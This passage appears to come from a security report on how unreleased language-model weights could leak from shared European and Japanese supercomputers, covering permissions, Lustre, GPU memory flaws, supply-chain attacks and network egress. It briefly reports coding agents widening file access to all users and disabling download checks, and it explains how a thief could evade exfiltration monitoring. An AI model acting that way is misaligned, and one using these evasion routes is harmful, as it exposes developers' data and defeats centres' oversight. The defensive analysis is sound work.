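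Researchers concluded from a count of personal directories in 2010 that scientists shared very few files. This suggests that a strict default works, because almost nobody loosens it. But the finding may not apply to teams that train language models, which share files constantly. The researchers also warned that they could not draw the same conclusion about centres with laxer defaults, where exposed files would be most likely.

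Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for a modern research cluster. NCSA's reason for changing its default suggests that the problem is real there, but doesn't show how common it is. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), which offers an experienced user's advice rather than measurements, calls default permissions on shared clusters "rarely sufficient" when checkpoints and trained models may contain sensitive information.

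### Why root gets past permissions

Linux does not apply file permissions to root, so that administrators can repair systems and help users. According to *Who can access my files?* from the Swedish centre NSC, some staff can access all users' data but may do so only when a user asks. An intruder who becomes root has the same access, and this policy would not stop them from using it.

LUMI and Alps both keep shared files on separate servers that run Lustre, an open-source parallel file system. Each login or compute node is a client that requests files from these servers over the network. Without protection, root on any client can read, change or delete any file. Administrators can turn on "root squash", which makes the servers treat root on a client as a user with almost no rights.

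Root squash does little against a determined intruder. An intruder with root access can take on the identity of any other user on the same node, including the model's developer, and request the file under that name. This works because the servers accept the identity the client reports, unless the centre has set up stronger checks.

A malicious user who gains administrator rights on LUMI or Roihu, for example through a zero-day flaw, "can read all other users' data stored on the shared filesystems", according to *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services* (2026), a page on the portal of the Language Bank of Finland (Kielipankki), which CSC maintains. The page describes the two supercomputers as of June 2026. The file system does not encrypt project data, and traffic between compute nodes is also unencrypted. LUMI has no security features beyond those it shares with Roihu. CSC therefore considers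 its supercomputers unsuitable for very sensitive data, such as medical personal data or state secrets, and advises caution with any personal data.

CSC's advice is for people whose data should not leak but for whom a leak would not be catastrophic. Its example is subsets of copyrighted data, as opposed to company or state secrets. An open model a few months before release fits this description fairly well. A model that a company plans to sell access to for years is a company secret, so CSC's reassurances about access control were not meant to cover it.

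LUMI's main defence is to stop users from becoming root. Its June document lists regular vulnerability scans, automatic monitoring, internal and external audits, and a division of duties among network, data centre and system administrators. LUMI promises to install critical patches "as soon as possible", but when Copy Fail became public, distributors had no patch ready.

### Giving each group its own part of the file system

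Lustre has stronger protections than root squash. The Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* recommends combining several of them when groups that don't trust each other share one file system.

Lustre's nodemap feature assigns client nodes to groups, which its developers call tenants. Administrators can restrict each tenant to its own branch of the directory tree. They can also give each tenant a separate range of user IDs, so that root on one tenant's node can impersonate only that tenant's users. With both restrictions in place, an intruder who became root on another tenant's node could not reach a model's checkpoints.

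However, Lustre normally recognises nodes by their network addresses, and a user with root access can change a node's address. According to *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025), the separation is reliable only if users have no root access on their nodes or if the centre adds strong authentication, which also requires each node to prove that it has the right secret key.

The bigger obstacle is that a node can belong to only one tenant at a time. Projects on a shared supercomputer use the same login nodes, and a compute node may run one project's weather model in the morning and another's language model in the afternoon. To separate projects this way, a centre would have to reserve login and compute nodes for each tenant, which comes close to building a secure partition. The Lustre Collective's slides from the 2026 Lustre user group, *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud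 in 2026*, still list the one-tenant limit, weak tenant authentication and weak encryption as open problems. Developers are working on a version that identifies tenants by key instead of by address, so several could use one node.

Some centres use these features. Buisson (2018) presented a deployment in Uppsala that combined nodemaps and separate directory trees with a virtual network for each tenant. The Sanger Institute (2021), a British genome research centre, confines each project on its private cloud to one subdirectory. Neither system is known for training national models.

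CSCS divides Alps among tenants, and Schuppli and colleagues write that the storage has to support this division. Which Lustre features CSCS uses for this is unconfirmed. LUMI's June document lists ordinary Unix permissions as the access control for files and does not mention nodemaps or key-based authentication of nodes. The file access controls at Jülich, Barcelona and ABCI are also unconfirmed.

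### Does encryption help?

Encryption could protect a checkpoint as it crosses the network between nodes and servers, or while it is stored on disk. Lustre can encrypt network traffic with Kerberos or shared-key authentication, but only in the strictest mode of each.

Encrypting Lustre traffic with Kerberos slows it down. Diprose (2022) measured Kerberos performance on a cluster of 46 small virtual machines, and told a meeting of British Lustre users that the encrypted mode's performance "sucks". He also pointed out that this mode leaves files on disk unencrypted, and thought client-side encryption was probably the better approach.

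With client-side encryption, the node encrypts a file before sending it, so the network and servers never handle readable data, and even the storage administrators cannot read the file without the key. The University of Tübingen offers this on one of its clusters and warns users that their work may run up to 30% slower. A training job would probably slow down less, because it spends most of its time calculating.

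Buisson (2020), in *lustre*, explains in his threat model for Lustre that once a user has loaded the encryption key on a node, only ordinary file permissions restrict other users of that node. An attacker who can read the kernel's memory can steal every key in use. A training job needs the key for as long as it saves checkpoints, which for Apertus 70B would have meant about three months on around a thousand nodes.

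Client-side encryption would still have kept the intruders of 2020 from reading the encrypted files directly if they had been root only on a login node where nobody had loaded the key. They could have seen the files' sizes and dates, which Lustre does not hide, and deleted the files.

Encryption protects checkpoints less when jobs start automatically. Each new job needs the password, and jobs start at night and at weekends, when the user may not be there to enter it. Tübingen suggests storing the password in a file that only the user can read. That file has to be outside the encrypted folder, so an intruder with root on a login node could probably read it and unlock the checkpoints.

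CSC recommends keeping sensitive data on its machines encrypted, decrypting it only while processing it, and deleting the processed copy immediately. A team could treat old checkpoints similarly by encrypting each one with a public key and keeping the private key, which decrypts it, off the supercomputer. The latest checkpoint, usually the one most worth stealing, would have to stay readable so that training could resume after a crash. The method would protect the finished model much better, because nothing on the machine needs to read it after the last job.

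### How many copies, and for how long

Besides the full checkpoints, teams training a model make smaller, weights-only copies for testing and often convert those copies to other formats. Any of these files could have the wrong permissions.

How soon a team must delete old checkpoints depends on its storage limit. LUMI gives each project 50 TB of scratch space by default and can raise this to 500 TB, according to LUMI's *Overview*. Full checkpoints of a 70B model would fill the default space after

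50 TB ÷ 840 GB ≈ 60 checkpoints,

or about a day at the rate of the Apertus run. A full checkpoint of a 7B model takes only 84 GB, so almost 600 of them fit. LUMI charges projects for storage by the hour, which gives teams some reason to clean up, but a small team could easily leave dozens of old checkpoints on disk for months.

The centre won't necessarily delete checkpoints left in scratch space. LUMI promises at least three months' notice before it turns on automatic cleaning of that space. CSC deletes scratch files on its national machines after 180 days, or after 90 days for projects with a quota of at least 5 TiB. A project training a 70B model would fall under the 90-day rule, because 5 TiB holds only six full checkpoints.

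When a LUMI project ends, its members can no longer run jobs but can still read its files for 90 days, after which LUMI deletes them. Sweden's Arrhenius follows the same rule, according to NAISS. A student or visitor whom nobody has removed from the project can still copy the model during those 90 days.

Data can remain recoverable after it expires. At GWDG in Göttingen, it first goes into a cleanup directory, from which support staff can recover it, according to GWDG's *Data Retention Policy*. A team that wants its weights gone should ask when the centre erases them permanently.

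LUMI makes no backups, so it tells users to keep copies of important data elsewhere. This means fewer copies at the centre but more on university servers, external disks and other supercomputers, each with its own permissions and administrators.

### Links that anyone can open

LUMI suggests LUMI-O, a separate storage service, as one place for backups. It stores files in containers called buckets, which users can reach from any computer with an internet connection. By default, only members of a project can open its buckets, using an access key that can last up to a year when first created, according to LUMI. Someone who stole the key could download the checkpoints without the SSH key or certificate needed to use LUMI's login nodes.

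Members can also create a link that lets anyone who has it download a private file for a limited time. LUMI's *Sharing access to data* uses one hour as an example. Downloading 140 GB in that time takes

140 GB ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 39 MB per second,

which a university connection can usually manage. The link stops working early if the access key that signed it expires. Until then, anyone who receives a forwarded copy of the email can use it too.

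A user can also make a whole bucket public. LUMI's setup tool creates a public destination for uploads, and anyone on the internet can read the files sent there. A user who enters the wrong destination in an upload command could therefore publish an unreleased model. This is worse than the loosened directory in the earlier example, which exposed the file only to people with accounts. A public file's address consists of the project number and the names the team gave the bucket and the file, so an outsider might be able to guess it.

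LUMI warns users to be very careful with bucket access settings and to check afterwards that private files are private. If a team gives another project access to a bucket and later makes the bucket private again, the other project keeps its access until someone removes it separately. CSCS runs a similar service in which users can also share files through public links (CSCS, *Object Storage*).

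## Can one job read what another left on a GPU or node?

A job can sometimes read what another left behind. Researchers have read another user's chatbot conversation from a shared AMD GPU, and files in a compute node's memory can remain after the job that wrote them ends. But a large training run divides its model among several nodes, so the data left on one node would give an attacker only a fragment. The whole model is exposed mainly when a team loads it onto a single node to test it.

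### What a job leaves behind

On LUMI, jobs in the main GPU partition (a group of nodes with its own rules) can last at most two days, according to LUMI's *Slurm partitions*. A three-month training run would therefore release its nodes about 45 times, and each time the scheduler could assign them to other users. The table shows where data could remain.

| Place | What a training job may leave there | Who should clear it |
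|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | Weights and optimiser data | The GPU's driver |
| GPU local memory and registers | Fragments of the latest calculation | The driver, if an administrator has turned this on for AMD GPUs |
| The node's main memory | Training text, copies of weights | Linux |
| Shared-memory directory | Files that nobody deleted | The user, or the centre's clean-up script |
| Local disk, if the node has one | Files that nobody deleted | The user, or the centre's clean-up script |

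Linux overwrites main memory with zeros before giving it to another program, so the next user can't read what an earlier program left there. But files in the directory /dev/shm, which Linux keeps in main memory instead of on a disk, stay there until someone deletes them or the node restarts. Ordinary file permissions determine who can read them.

Suppose a developer copies a finished 70B model into /dev/shm because programs load it faster from there. The job reaches its time limit before the script runs its last line, which would have deleted the copy. If the umask was 022, the next user of the node can read all 140 GB.

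Centres can prevent one job from reading what another left behind. Slurm can run a clean-up script as root after every job and give each job private temporary directories that disappear when the job ends. Both depend on how the centre has configured Slurm, and the settings at LUMI, Alps, Jülich, Barcelona and ABCI are unconfirmed.

AI agents may make such leftovers more common. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen et al., 2026) studied Harvard's research cluster in July 2026 and found coding agents using /dev/shm as scratch space and responding to errors by giving every user on the machine access to files. People running agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. The study does not report anyone reading another user's leftovers.

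### Reading a conversation from a GPU

A GPU has a large main memory, which holds the model, and many compute units that do the arithmetic. Each compute unit has its own fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, where programs copy numbers while working on them.

Academic researchers showed years ago that Nvidia GPUs leaked data between programs through several kinds of memory, including local memory, and even between virtual machines. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a similar flaw in other makers' GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes how a program could read whatever the previous program had left in local memory. An attacker needed only an ordinary account that could run GPU programs, and could read the data with fewer than ten lines of code. GPUs do not log such reads, so a victim would be very unlikely to notice.

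For their demonstration, one user ran a 7B language model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, while another user listened. The GPU ran one short task at a time, so the listener's tasks could run in between the victim's. The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so each read collected

84 × 64 KB ≈ 5.5 MB.

Over a single question to the model, the reads added up to 181 MB.

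The listener first compared the leaked fragments with public models to identify the one the victim was using. It then waited for the model's last layer, which turns the output of the earlier layers into words. That layer's weights were too large to steal this way, but its input fitted into local memory. The listener repeated the last calculation with weights from the public copy of the model and recovered the answer with few errors.

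An unreleased model would be harder to eavesdrop on because the attacker has no public copy of its last layer. But developers often continue training a public model, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5. The public model's last layer might then be similar enough for the attacker to roughly reconstruct the conversation. Because the attack exposes conversations rather than model weights, it would matter a great deal to a hospital testing a model on patient records, and much less to a developer worried about stolen weights.

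The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google also found it in some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their current products were not affected. Intel did not reply, but Sorensen and Khlaaf found no leak in the two Intel GPUs they tested. They suspect that Nvidia's GPUs were unaffected because the earlier research had made the company aware of the problem.

### Was LUMI affected?

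Alps, JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 and ABCI 3.0 train models on Nvidia GPUs, so LeftoverLocals should not work there. LUMI's main GPUs are AMD's MI250X.

LUMI's MI250X GPUs were almost certainly vulnerable to LeftoverLocals. AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists the closely related MI210 and MI250 but not the MI250X. Its "MI250" may not include the MI250X, since AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference*, about a different flaw fixed in July 2026, lists the two separately. However, AMD wrote code to clear local memory on the whole MI200 generation, which includes the MI250X. The message that introduced the code, *[PATCH v3] drm/amdgpu/gfx9* (Deucher, 2024), warns that without it one workload could read data left by the one before.

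AMD's fix is an optional operating mode that makes programs take turns on the GPU and wipes the local memory and registers between them, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*. Registers are even smaller than local memory and hold the numbers in use at that moment. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin had found a way to read leftover image data from registers, and AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same mode to protect against this.

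The mode is off by default because it makes programs that would have run side by side wait for each other. The wiping is fast. AMD's engineers estimated a theoretical minimum of 2,176 clock cycles, which is little more than a millionth of a second on an MI250X. An administrator can start the wipe by hand without turning the mode on, so a centre that gives each GPU to one job at a time could have its clean-up script wipe the GPU after every job with almost no delay.

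It is unclear whether LUMI does either. AMD's fix for the MI250 requires version 6.3.1 of ROCm, its software for running calculations on GPUs. Eviden, which makes supercomputers, added that version to its bulletin *Vulnerability in AMD (GPU Kernel)* (2024) in January 2025, a year after the disclosure. LUMI used ROCm 6.0.3 until its update of January 2026. It now has 6.3.4, but according to *Changes after the update of January 2026* (2026), the driver that came with the update is package 6.3.60300. That number appears to match release 6.3.0, which would be slightly too old. LUMI may have installed the fix separately, but an administrator would still have to turn the mode on.

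Updating a GPU driver is as awkward as updating a kernel, so LUMI could not simply install a newer one when the flaw became public. The January update forced many users to recompile their programs, and LUMI held every waiting GPU job until its owner had checked that the software still worked.

Other AMD customers got less help from their supplier. Eviden marked two of its server models as "Unpatched", meaning that the flaw was presumably present and Eviden did not plan to supply its own fix. It told customers to install AMD's driver instead. Eviden did not know of anyone who had exploited the flaw.

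For someone trying to steal weights, GPU main memory is a much better target than local memory. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that its Linux drivers did not always clear main memory before another program used it. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* rates the confidentiality risk as high, but AMD believes products using ROCm are not affected. LUMI uses ROCm, so if AMD is right, this flaw does not affect it.

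Flaws in the driver can also expose the node itself, because the driver is part of the Linux kernel. Eviden's bulletin covers a 2023 flaw that could let an ordinary user crash a machine with AMD GPUs or read confidential system memory. Eviden rated its severity 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for LeftoverLocals.

### Whole nodes and shared nodes

Large training runs have their nodes to themselves. On LUMI, jobs in the main GPU partition, standard-g, get whole nodes, up to 1,024 at a time. The only leftover data to worry about is therefore what remains on a node when the next job starts.

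Smaller jobs can share a node with other users' jobs. In the small-g partition, which allows up to four nodes per job, and in dev-g, which is for debugging, users can request part of a node, and the scheduler may give the rest to someone else. Developers tend to use these partitions to test a new checkpoint or try out a script. *Responsible use of LUMI-C and LUMI-G* explains that they can avoid sharing in small-g by adding an option to the job request that reserves the whole node. LUMI then charges the project for the full node.

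Roihu also has some partitions that accept only full-node requests and others that allocate parts of nodes, according to CSC's *Available batch job partitions*. The node-sharing rules of MareNostrum 5, Alps, ABCI and the Jülich machines are unconfirmed.

Sharing a node is safer than sharing a GPU. Two jobs on one node normally have different GPUs, each with its own local memory, so neither job can interrupt the other's calculations in the way LeftoverLocals requires. But the jobs share the node's processors, main memory and operating system. If one job's user becomes root through a flaw such as Copy Fail, they could read the other job's memory while it runs, including weights not yet saved to disk.

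When programs share a GPU, one can also use a side channel to infer secrets about another from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. This would more easily reveal a model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, than its billions of exact weights. Developers of open models already publish the architecture.

A bit-flip attack changes data instead of reading it. The attacker accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that a bit in a neighbouring row changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto did this on an Nvidia workstation GPU and ruined the accuracy of another user's image-recognition model by changing a single bit. Error-correcting memory, which is generally turned on in data-centre GPUs, repairs such single errors. The attacker and the model shared a GPU, so a training run that has whole nodes to itself would not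 be exposed to this form of the attack.

Data can also leak between virtual machines, which let several customers each run their own operating system on one computer. In May 2026 AMD disclosed that an administrator of one virtual machine could access another's register data on the MI210 and two newer GPU models. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) lists the flaw as moderate, with a severity score of 4.6. Users who submit ordinary Slurm jobs do not have administrator rights, so the flaw matters mainly to centres that also rent out virtual machines.

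Centres have a financial reason to share GPUs more. At Harvard, 44% of the jobs that Zheng and colleagues examined made little use of the GPU's processors or memory, although the scheduler usually gives each job whole GPUs. Running two such jobs on one GPU would save a lot of expensive hardware, but it would also create the conditions that LeftoverLocals needs. AMD's protective mode would cancel much of the saving because it makes the jobs take turns.

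### How much of a model is on one node?

A LUMI GPU node has four MI250X GPUs with 128 GB of memory each, or 512 GB in total. Training a 70B model requires 840 GB for weights and optimiser data, so the training program has to split the model across nodes. Large runs train many copies of the split model at once, each on different text.

Suppose a run uses 1,024 nodes, with each copy of the model spread evenly over eight of them. There would be 128 copies, and each node would hold

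140 GB ÷ 8 = 17.5 GB

of weights, counted at 2 bytes each. A thief who somehow read all of one node's GPU memory would get an eighth of the model, which is useless for running it. A second node might add nothing new, because 128 nodes hold each eighth. If the thief got the contents of randomly chosen nodes, collecting all eight parts would take on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22 nodes.

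The parts would also have to come from about the same moment in training, because the weights keep changing. No published flaw is known to expose GPU main memory on LUMI in this way.

LeftoverLocals would yield far less. An MI250X has 220 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one node holds

4 × 220 × 64 KB ≈ 58 MB.

Much of the leftover data would be temporary results rather than weights. A thief can read it only once after the training job ends, because nothing refills the memory with the victim's data. The table compares these leaks with copying the checkpoint file, which takes a few minutes from any account that can open it.

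| What the thief reads | Most it could yield | Share of the 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory of one LUMI node after a training job | 58 MB | 0.04% |
| GPU main memory of one node, model split over eight | 17.5 GB | 12.5% |
| GPU main memory of one node testing the finished model | 140 GB | 100% |
| Copy left in /dev/shm | 140 GB | 100% |
| Checkpoint file | 140 GB | 100% |

Testing is riskier than training because a finished 70B model fits on one LUMI node and leaves memory free. Developers also test on the smaller partitions, where they are more likely to share a node with other users and to copy files by hand. A team can remove most of the risk by reserving the whole node for each test and deleting its files from /dev/shm even when the job fails. It should also ask the centre what its clean-up script does after every job.

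## What can users' software bring in, and what can leave over the network?

Any program that a model developer starts on a supercomputer can open every file the developer can open, including the checkpoints, and strangers wrote most of those programs. In December 2022 and again in spring 2026, attackers put code that steals keys and passwords into packages that AI developers use. No published evidence shows that any of it ran on a supercomputer, but centres in Singapore and Brussels warned their users. The centre's network rules determine what such code could send out. LUMI's compute nodes have internet access, while MareNostrum 5 blocks outgoing connections for ordinary users.

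### Why users install their own software

Centres install compilers and common libraries for everyone, but AI software changes too fast for a small staff to keep up. Schuppli and colleagues explain that most AI researchers at CSCS already know how to use containers. Suppliers publish containers that include PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, and users can add whatever is missing. LUMI runs containers with Singularity, according to Aalborg University. Researchers can also install packages with pip or Conda, or compile programs with Spack or EasyBuild, which follow a recipe listing the source code to download and the settings to use.

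Users can install software without an administrator because it goes into their own directories. Linux grants file access based on the user running a program, not the program's author, so a package for drawing charts can read a 140 GB weights file if the user can. Putting the package in a container adds little protection, because a training job inside the container needs access to the project's directory to read its data and save checkpoints.

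Nobody checks most of this software before users install it. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Security advisory regarding Python/Conda/pip/PyPI* (2021) warned users of Harvard's cluster that anyone can add packages to PyPI, the public site from which pip downloads Python software. Some malicious packages had names that were slight misspellings of other packages' names, so a user could install one through a typing error.

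AI agents now install some of users' software. On Harvard's cluster in July 2026, Zheng and colleagues found that 58.1% of the people running coding agents used them to copy code from hosting sites or install packages. Some agents downloaded a script and ran it immediately, or turned off the check that a download comes from the right server. 16.3% of these users had given their agents extensions, such as plugins, which run as the user. A malicious extension could therefore submit jobs and change files in any project directory that the user's group can write to.

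### PyTorch, December 2022

PyTorch's developers publish a test version, called the nightly, every day. In 2022 it needed a small package called torchtriton, which they kept on their own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead, an attack known as dependency confusion. According to PyTorch, everyone who installed the nightly on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December got the false package. SC Media reported more than 2,300 downloads.

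The malicious code ran only if the user's program loaded the package, since PyTorch did not load it by default. It then collected the username, the environment variables (settings that often include passwords for online services), the first 1,000 files in the home directory and the contents of the directory that holds SSH keys. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more.

It could not have taken a checkpoint, because the weights of a 70B model are more than a million times larger than the size limit. An SSH private key is well under the limit, though, and a thief with a working key can log in later and copy the weights.

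The code hid stolen data in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. A firewall that blocked web traffic but allowed these lookups would have missed it. The method is much less suited to stealing model weights, because a DNS name can have at most 253 characters, so sending 140 GB would take more than 500 million lookups.

Nagoya University's *Security information about PyTorch* (2023) passed the warning on to users on 4 January, four days after PyTorch published it.

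### LiteLLM and the attacks of 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many different language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, using a token that let them publish as the real developers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the token had leaked through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised.

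Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI's staff blocked those versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version instead of a specific one, so they picked up the malicious code immediately.

Singapore's national supercomputing centre, NSCC, warned its users in *Security Alert* about malicious code in the Python package LiteLLM. The code ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM, and searched for SSH keys, environment variables and cloud passwords. A Python job on a thousand nodes would have run it on every node. Some users may have had LiteLLM without knowing it, because popular AI frameworks install it automatically. NSCC told users to check anything they had installed during a period of more than five hours, about twice as long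 as the exposure PyPI measured.

VUB-HPC, the cluster team at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also warned its users in *LiteLLM python package compromised*. The centrally installed software was safe because it did not include LiteLLM, but the warning also covered users' laptops and any other system they had access to. A developer who installed the package at home could have had their key to a supercomputer stolen, even if the supercomputer never ran the malicious code.

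Neither centre has reported a compromised account. Nothing published connects the LiteLLM attack with the break-in at NSCC two months later.

The same campaign produced malicious images on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing container images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. Security companies blame the campaign on a group called TeamPCP. In April, Satou (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, reported in *TeamPCP strikes again* that attackers had compromised three versions of Xinference, a package for running language models. TeamPCP denied involvement and blamed a copycat.

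Model developers use PyTorch Lightning to organise training runs. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes a credential stealer in versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, and advises anyone who installed them to treat the whole system as compromised. Supercomputer users would find this advice hard to follow, because they can reinstall software only in their own directories and have to rely on the centre to search the rest of the system.

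These attacks went after credentials, but a similar program could just as well look for the largest file it can open.

Two habits would have stopped most of the LiteLLM infections. One is using a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package with a digital fingerprint, so that the installer refuses anything else. The other is setting what PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, which makes the installer ignore packages newer than, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have lasted longer than LiteLLM's exposure. It would have protected PyTorch users only until about 28 December 2022, because the false package stayed up for at least five days. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so users need some other way to learn of urgent ones.

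### Models and containers that run code

A downloaded model can also contain a program. Developers have often saved PyTorch models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. The computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add their own. Schuppli and colleagues name malicious models as a risk on Alps and cite a news report about 100 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They do not report finding any on Alps.

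Developers of national models regularly download other people's models, at least to compare test scores. They can choose files in the newer safetensors format, which holds only numbers and a short description of those numbers. Recent versions of PyTorch also block arbitrary code in pickled files by default.

A team's own checkpoints can be dangerous if its training program still loads pickled files the old way, which lets code inside them run. If an intruder takes over a student's account and the whole project group can write to the checkpoint directory, the intruder could add code to the latest checkpoint. That code would run with the lead developer's permissions the next time the developer's job resumed training, giving the intruder access to everything the developer can reach, including files the student could not open.

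Containers protect the rest of the machine less than many users assume. A container uses the kernel of the computer it runs on, whereas a virtual machine has its own operating system. Code in a container can therefore exploit a kernel flaw to become root on the node, which is called a container escape. This made Copy Fail, the kernel flaw of April 2026, dangerous even at centres that let users run software only in containers.

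The software that starts containers can have flaws too. In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed one in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the host. The flaw matters most to cloud companies that run different customers' containers on the same machine, but a supercomputer that used the toolkit would also have been vulnerable. No attack on a research centre through this flaw appears to have become public.

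### What CSCS found on Alps

Schuppli and colleagues write from the perspective of a centre that had recently taken in many AI researchers. They consider AI code a more attractive target than other scientific code because the AI community is much larger and changes faster, and its computers are powerful and well connected. They add that public interest in AI raises the stakes of any incident.

The only misuse the paper describes is attempts to run a captcha cracker on CSCS's machines. Captchas are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, so a cracker can help someone create fake accounts or copy websites in bulk. The paper does not state whether a user or an intruder was responsible.

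Training data can also bring in malware. Some image collections list web addresses instead of containing the images, and some of those addresses have changed owners over the years. Schuppli and colleagues warn that a few now deliver malware. This matters more for models that handle images, such as Apertus 1.5, than for models trained only on text.

CSCS encourages users to keep their containers in a registry that scans them for known vulnerabilities. Such a scan would probably have missed LiteLLM's malicious versions in the hours when they were spreading, and the Trivy case shows that attackers can also compromise scanners themselves.

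The centre also has a firewall that monitors all outgoing traffic and flags anything suspicious. Staff can block the source while they investigate, and the centre aims to be able to cut off a single node or job.

### Which machines can reach the internet?

LUMI's compute nodes lost internet access for a week, apparently in August 2023. According to LUMI's *Compute nodes do not have internet access*, the staff treated this as a fault, apologised and fixed it. Jobs there can therefore normally download packages while they run, and can probably upload files too.

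According to BSC, MareNostrum 5 accepts outside connections only on its login nodes and allows no outgoing connections, so users have to start every transfer from their own computer. A credential stealer on the cluster could read a user's keys but would have no direct way to send them out.

BSC makes an exception for its own staff, who can use two login nodes with internet access, but only from the centre's internal network or through its VPN. The developers of Salamandra and ALIA work at BSC, so the people who train Spain's national models may be among the few users whose software can connect to the internet.

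The table adds two German examples and one Norwegian example to the five machines in this comparison. The German rules come from LRZ and from GWDG's *I cannot contact external servers/services*, and the Norwegian rules come from Sigma2's *Networking on nodes*.

| Machine | Outgoing connections from login nodes | Outgoing connections from compute nodes |
|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Probably open | Open |
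| MareNostrum 5 | Blocked, except on two staff-only nodes | Blocked |
| Alps | Open, with a monitoring firewall | Open, with a monitoring firewall |
| Jülich's machines | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ABCI 3.0 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SuperMUC-NG (LRZ) | Blocked | Blocked |
| Emmy and Grete (GWDG) | Web, SSH and file transfer only | Web and FTP through a relay, if the job requests it |
| Norway's national machines | Open | Open to software licence servers, otherwise unconfirmed |

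### Would anyone notice 140 GB leaving?

On LUMI or Alps, a program running under a model developer's account could upload the weights directly, and the centre would have to distinguish that upload from other users' transfers. The amount of data leaving these machines each day is unconfirmed, but the normal work of a single AI team gives an idea of the scale. A 140 GB file of stolen weights would be about 0.2% of the size of the Apertus training text, which took up 63 TB. A team that backed up one full 70B checkpoint to its university every night would upload 840 GB each time, six times the size of the stolen file.

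Suppose a centre flagged every account that sent out more than 50 GB in a day. A training team's nightly backup would trigger the alarm until someone added an exception, which would then also cover a thief using the same account. Without an exception, the thief could stay under the limit by spreading the copy over three days.

Checking the destination is more promising, since few users have a reason to send files to an unknown server abroad. But a thief can upload to a site that AI teams use regularly. The Apertus developers publish their intermediate checkpoints, so large uploads of weights to a public model site would be normal for them. A theft would differ only in the receiving account, which a firewall usually cannot see because the connection is encrypted.

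CSCS has rules that continuously monitor the volume of internet traffic, but it presents them as a way to control web crawling, which is banned on Alps. Crawling can lead websites to blacklist the centre's network addresses, which would affect all its users. It is unconfirmed whether the rules count uploads, which a thief would make, as well as the downloads that make up most of a crawler's traffic. Someone would also have to react quickly, because the copy would finish in under four minutes at the rate claimed by the seller of the Tianjin files.

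Blocking outgoing connections, as BSC does, makes detection easier because any attempt to connect is unusual. If staff record the blocked attempts, a single one from a training job is reason enough to call the job's owner. The block does not stop a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

A program can also get around a block on outgoing connections by using object storage in the same centre. If it copied the weights from a compute node to a public bucket like those on LUMI, the upload would not pass through a firewall at the edge of the centre. Only a later download from the storage service would.

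### What strict rules cost

Users of a closed machine have to bring everything with them. BSC tells them to upload all the data they need themselves. Sending the 63 TB of Apertus training text over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take

63 TB ÷ 0.125 GB per second ≈ 504,000 seconds,

or nearly six days, and the computer at the other end would have to stay connected throughout. On an open machine, a job could fetch the files directly from wherever they are stored.

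Software is even harder to bring in. A user who finds a package missing has to download it and all its dependencies elsewhere, then copy them in. Instead, users build their containers on a laptop or university server, which has an open internet connection that a credential stealer could use. Many AI teams also track their training runs on live charts from online services such as Weights & Biases, which cannot receive data from a node without outbound internet access.

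LRZ warns that version-control tools, which developers use to share code, may fail on SuperMUC-NG because they rely on outgoing SSH connections. It documents a workaround that sends the traffic back through the user's own incoming connection. The workaround leads only to an address the user has chosen, so malware could not use it to reach its own server. Norway's compute nodes can reach licence servers because some commercial programs need to contact one before they will start.

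GWDG's compute nodes in Göttingen have no internet access unless the user requests it when submitting a job, and even then the traffic goes through a relay. A team could download its packages in one job and train in another without internet access. Malware in the packages could still read the checkpoints during training, but it could not send anything out until a later job with internet access, or until the user ran it on a login node.

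Teams on open machines can get some of the same protection by separating their accounts. They can install and test new software in one project and keep the checkpoints in another, where they run only versions they have already pinned in a lock file. Coding agents would then work in the first project, under a user account that cannot open the second.

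## Can secure partitions and confidential computing protect a training run?

Neither secure partitions nor confidential computing can yet protect a run as large as a 70B model needs. Several centres have built secure partitions for medical records and similar data, with much stricter rules than ordinary partitions, but none is known to have hosted a large training run. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data even from a machine's administrators. In a 2026 test on one computer with eight GPUs, it slowed training by about 10–13%. A 70B run needs dozens of such computers, and the protection is weakest in the connections between them.

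### CSC's Sensitive Data services

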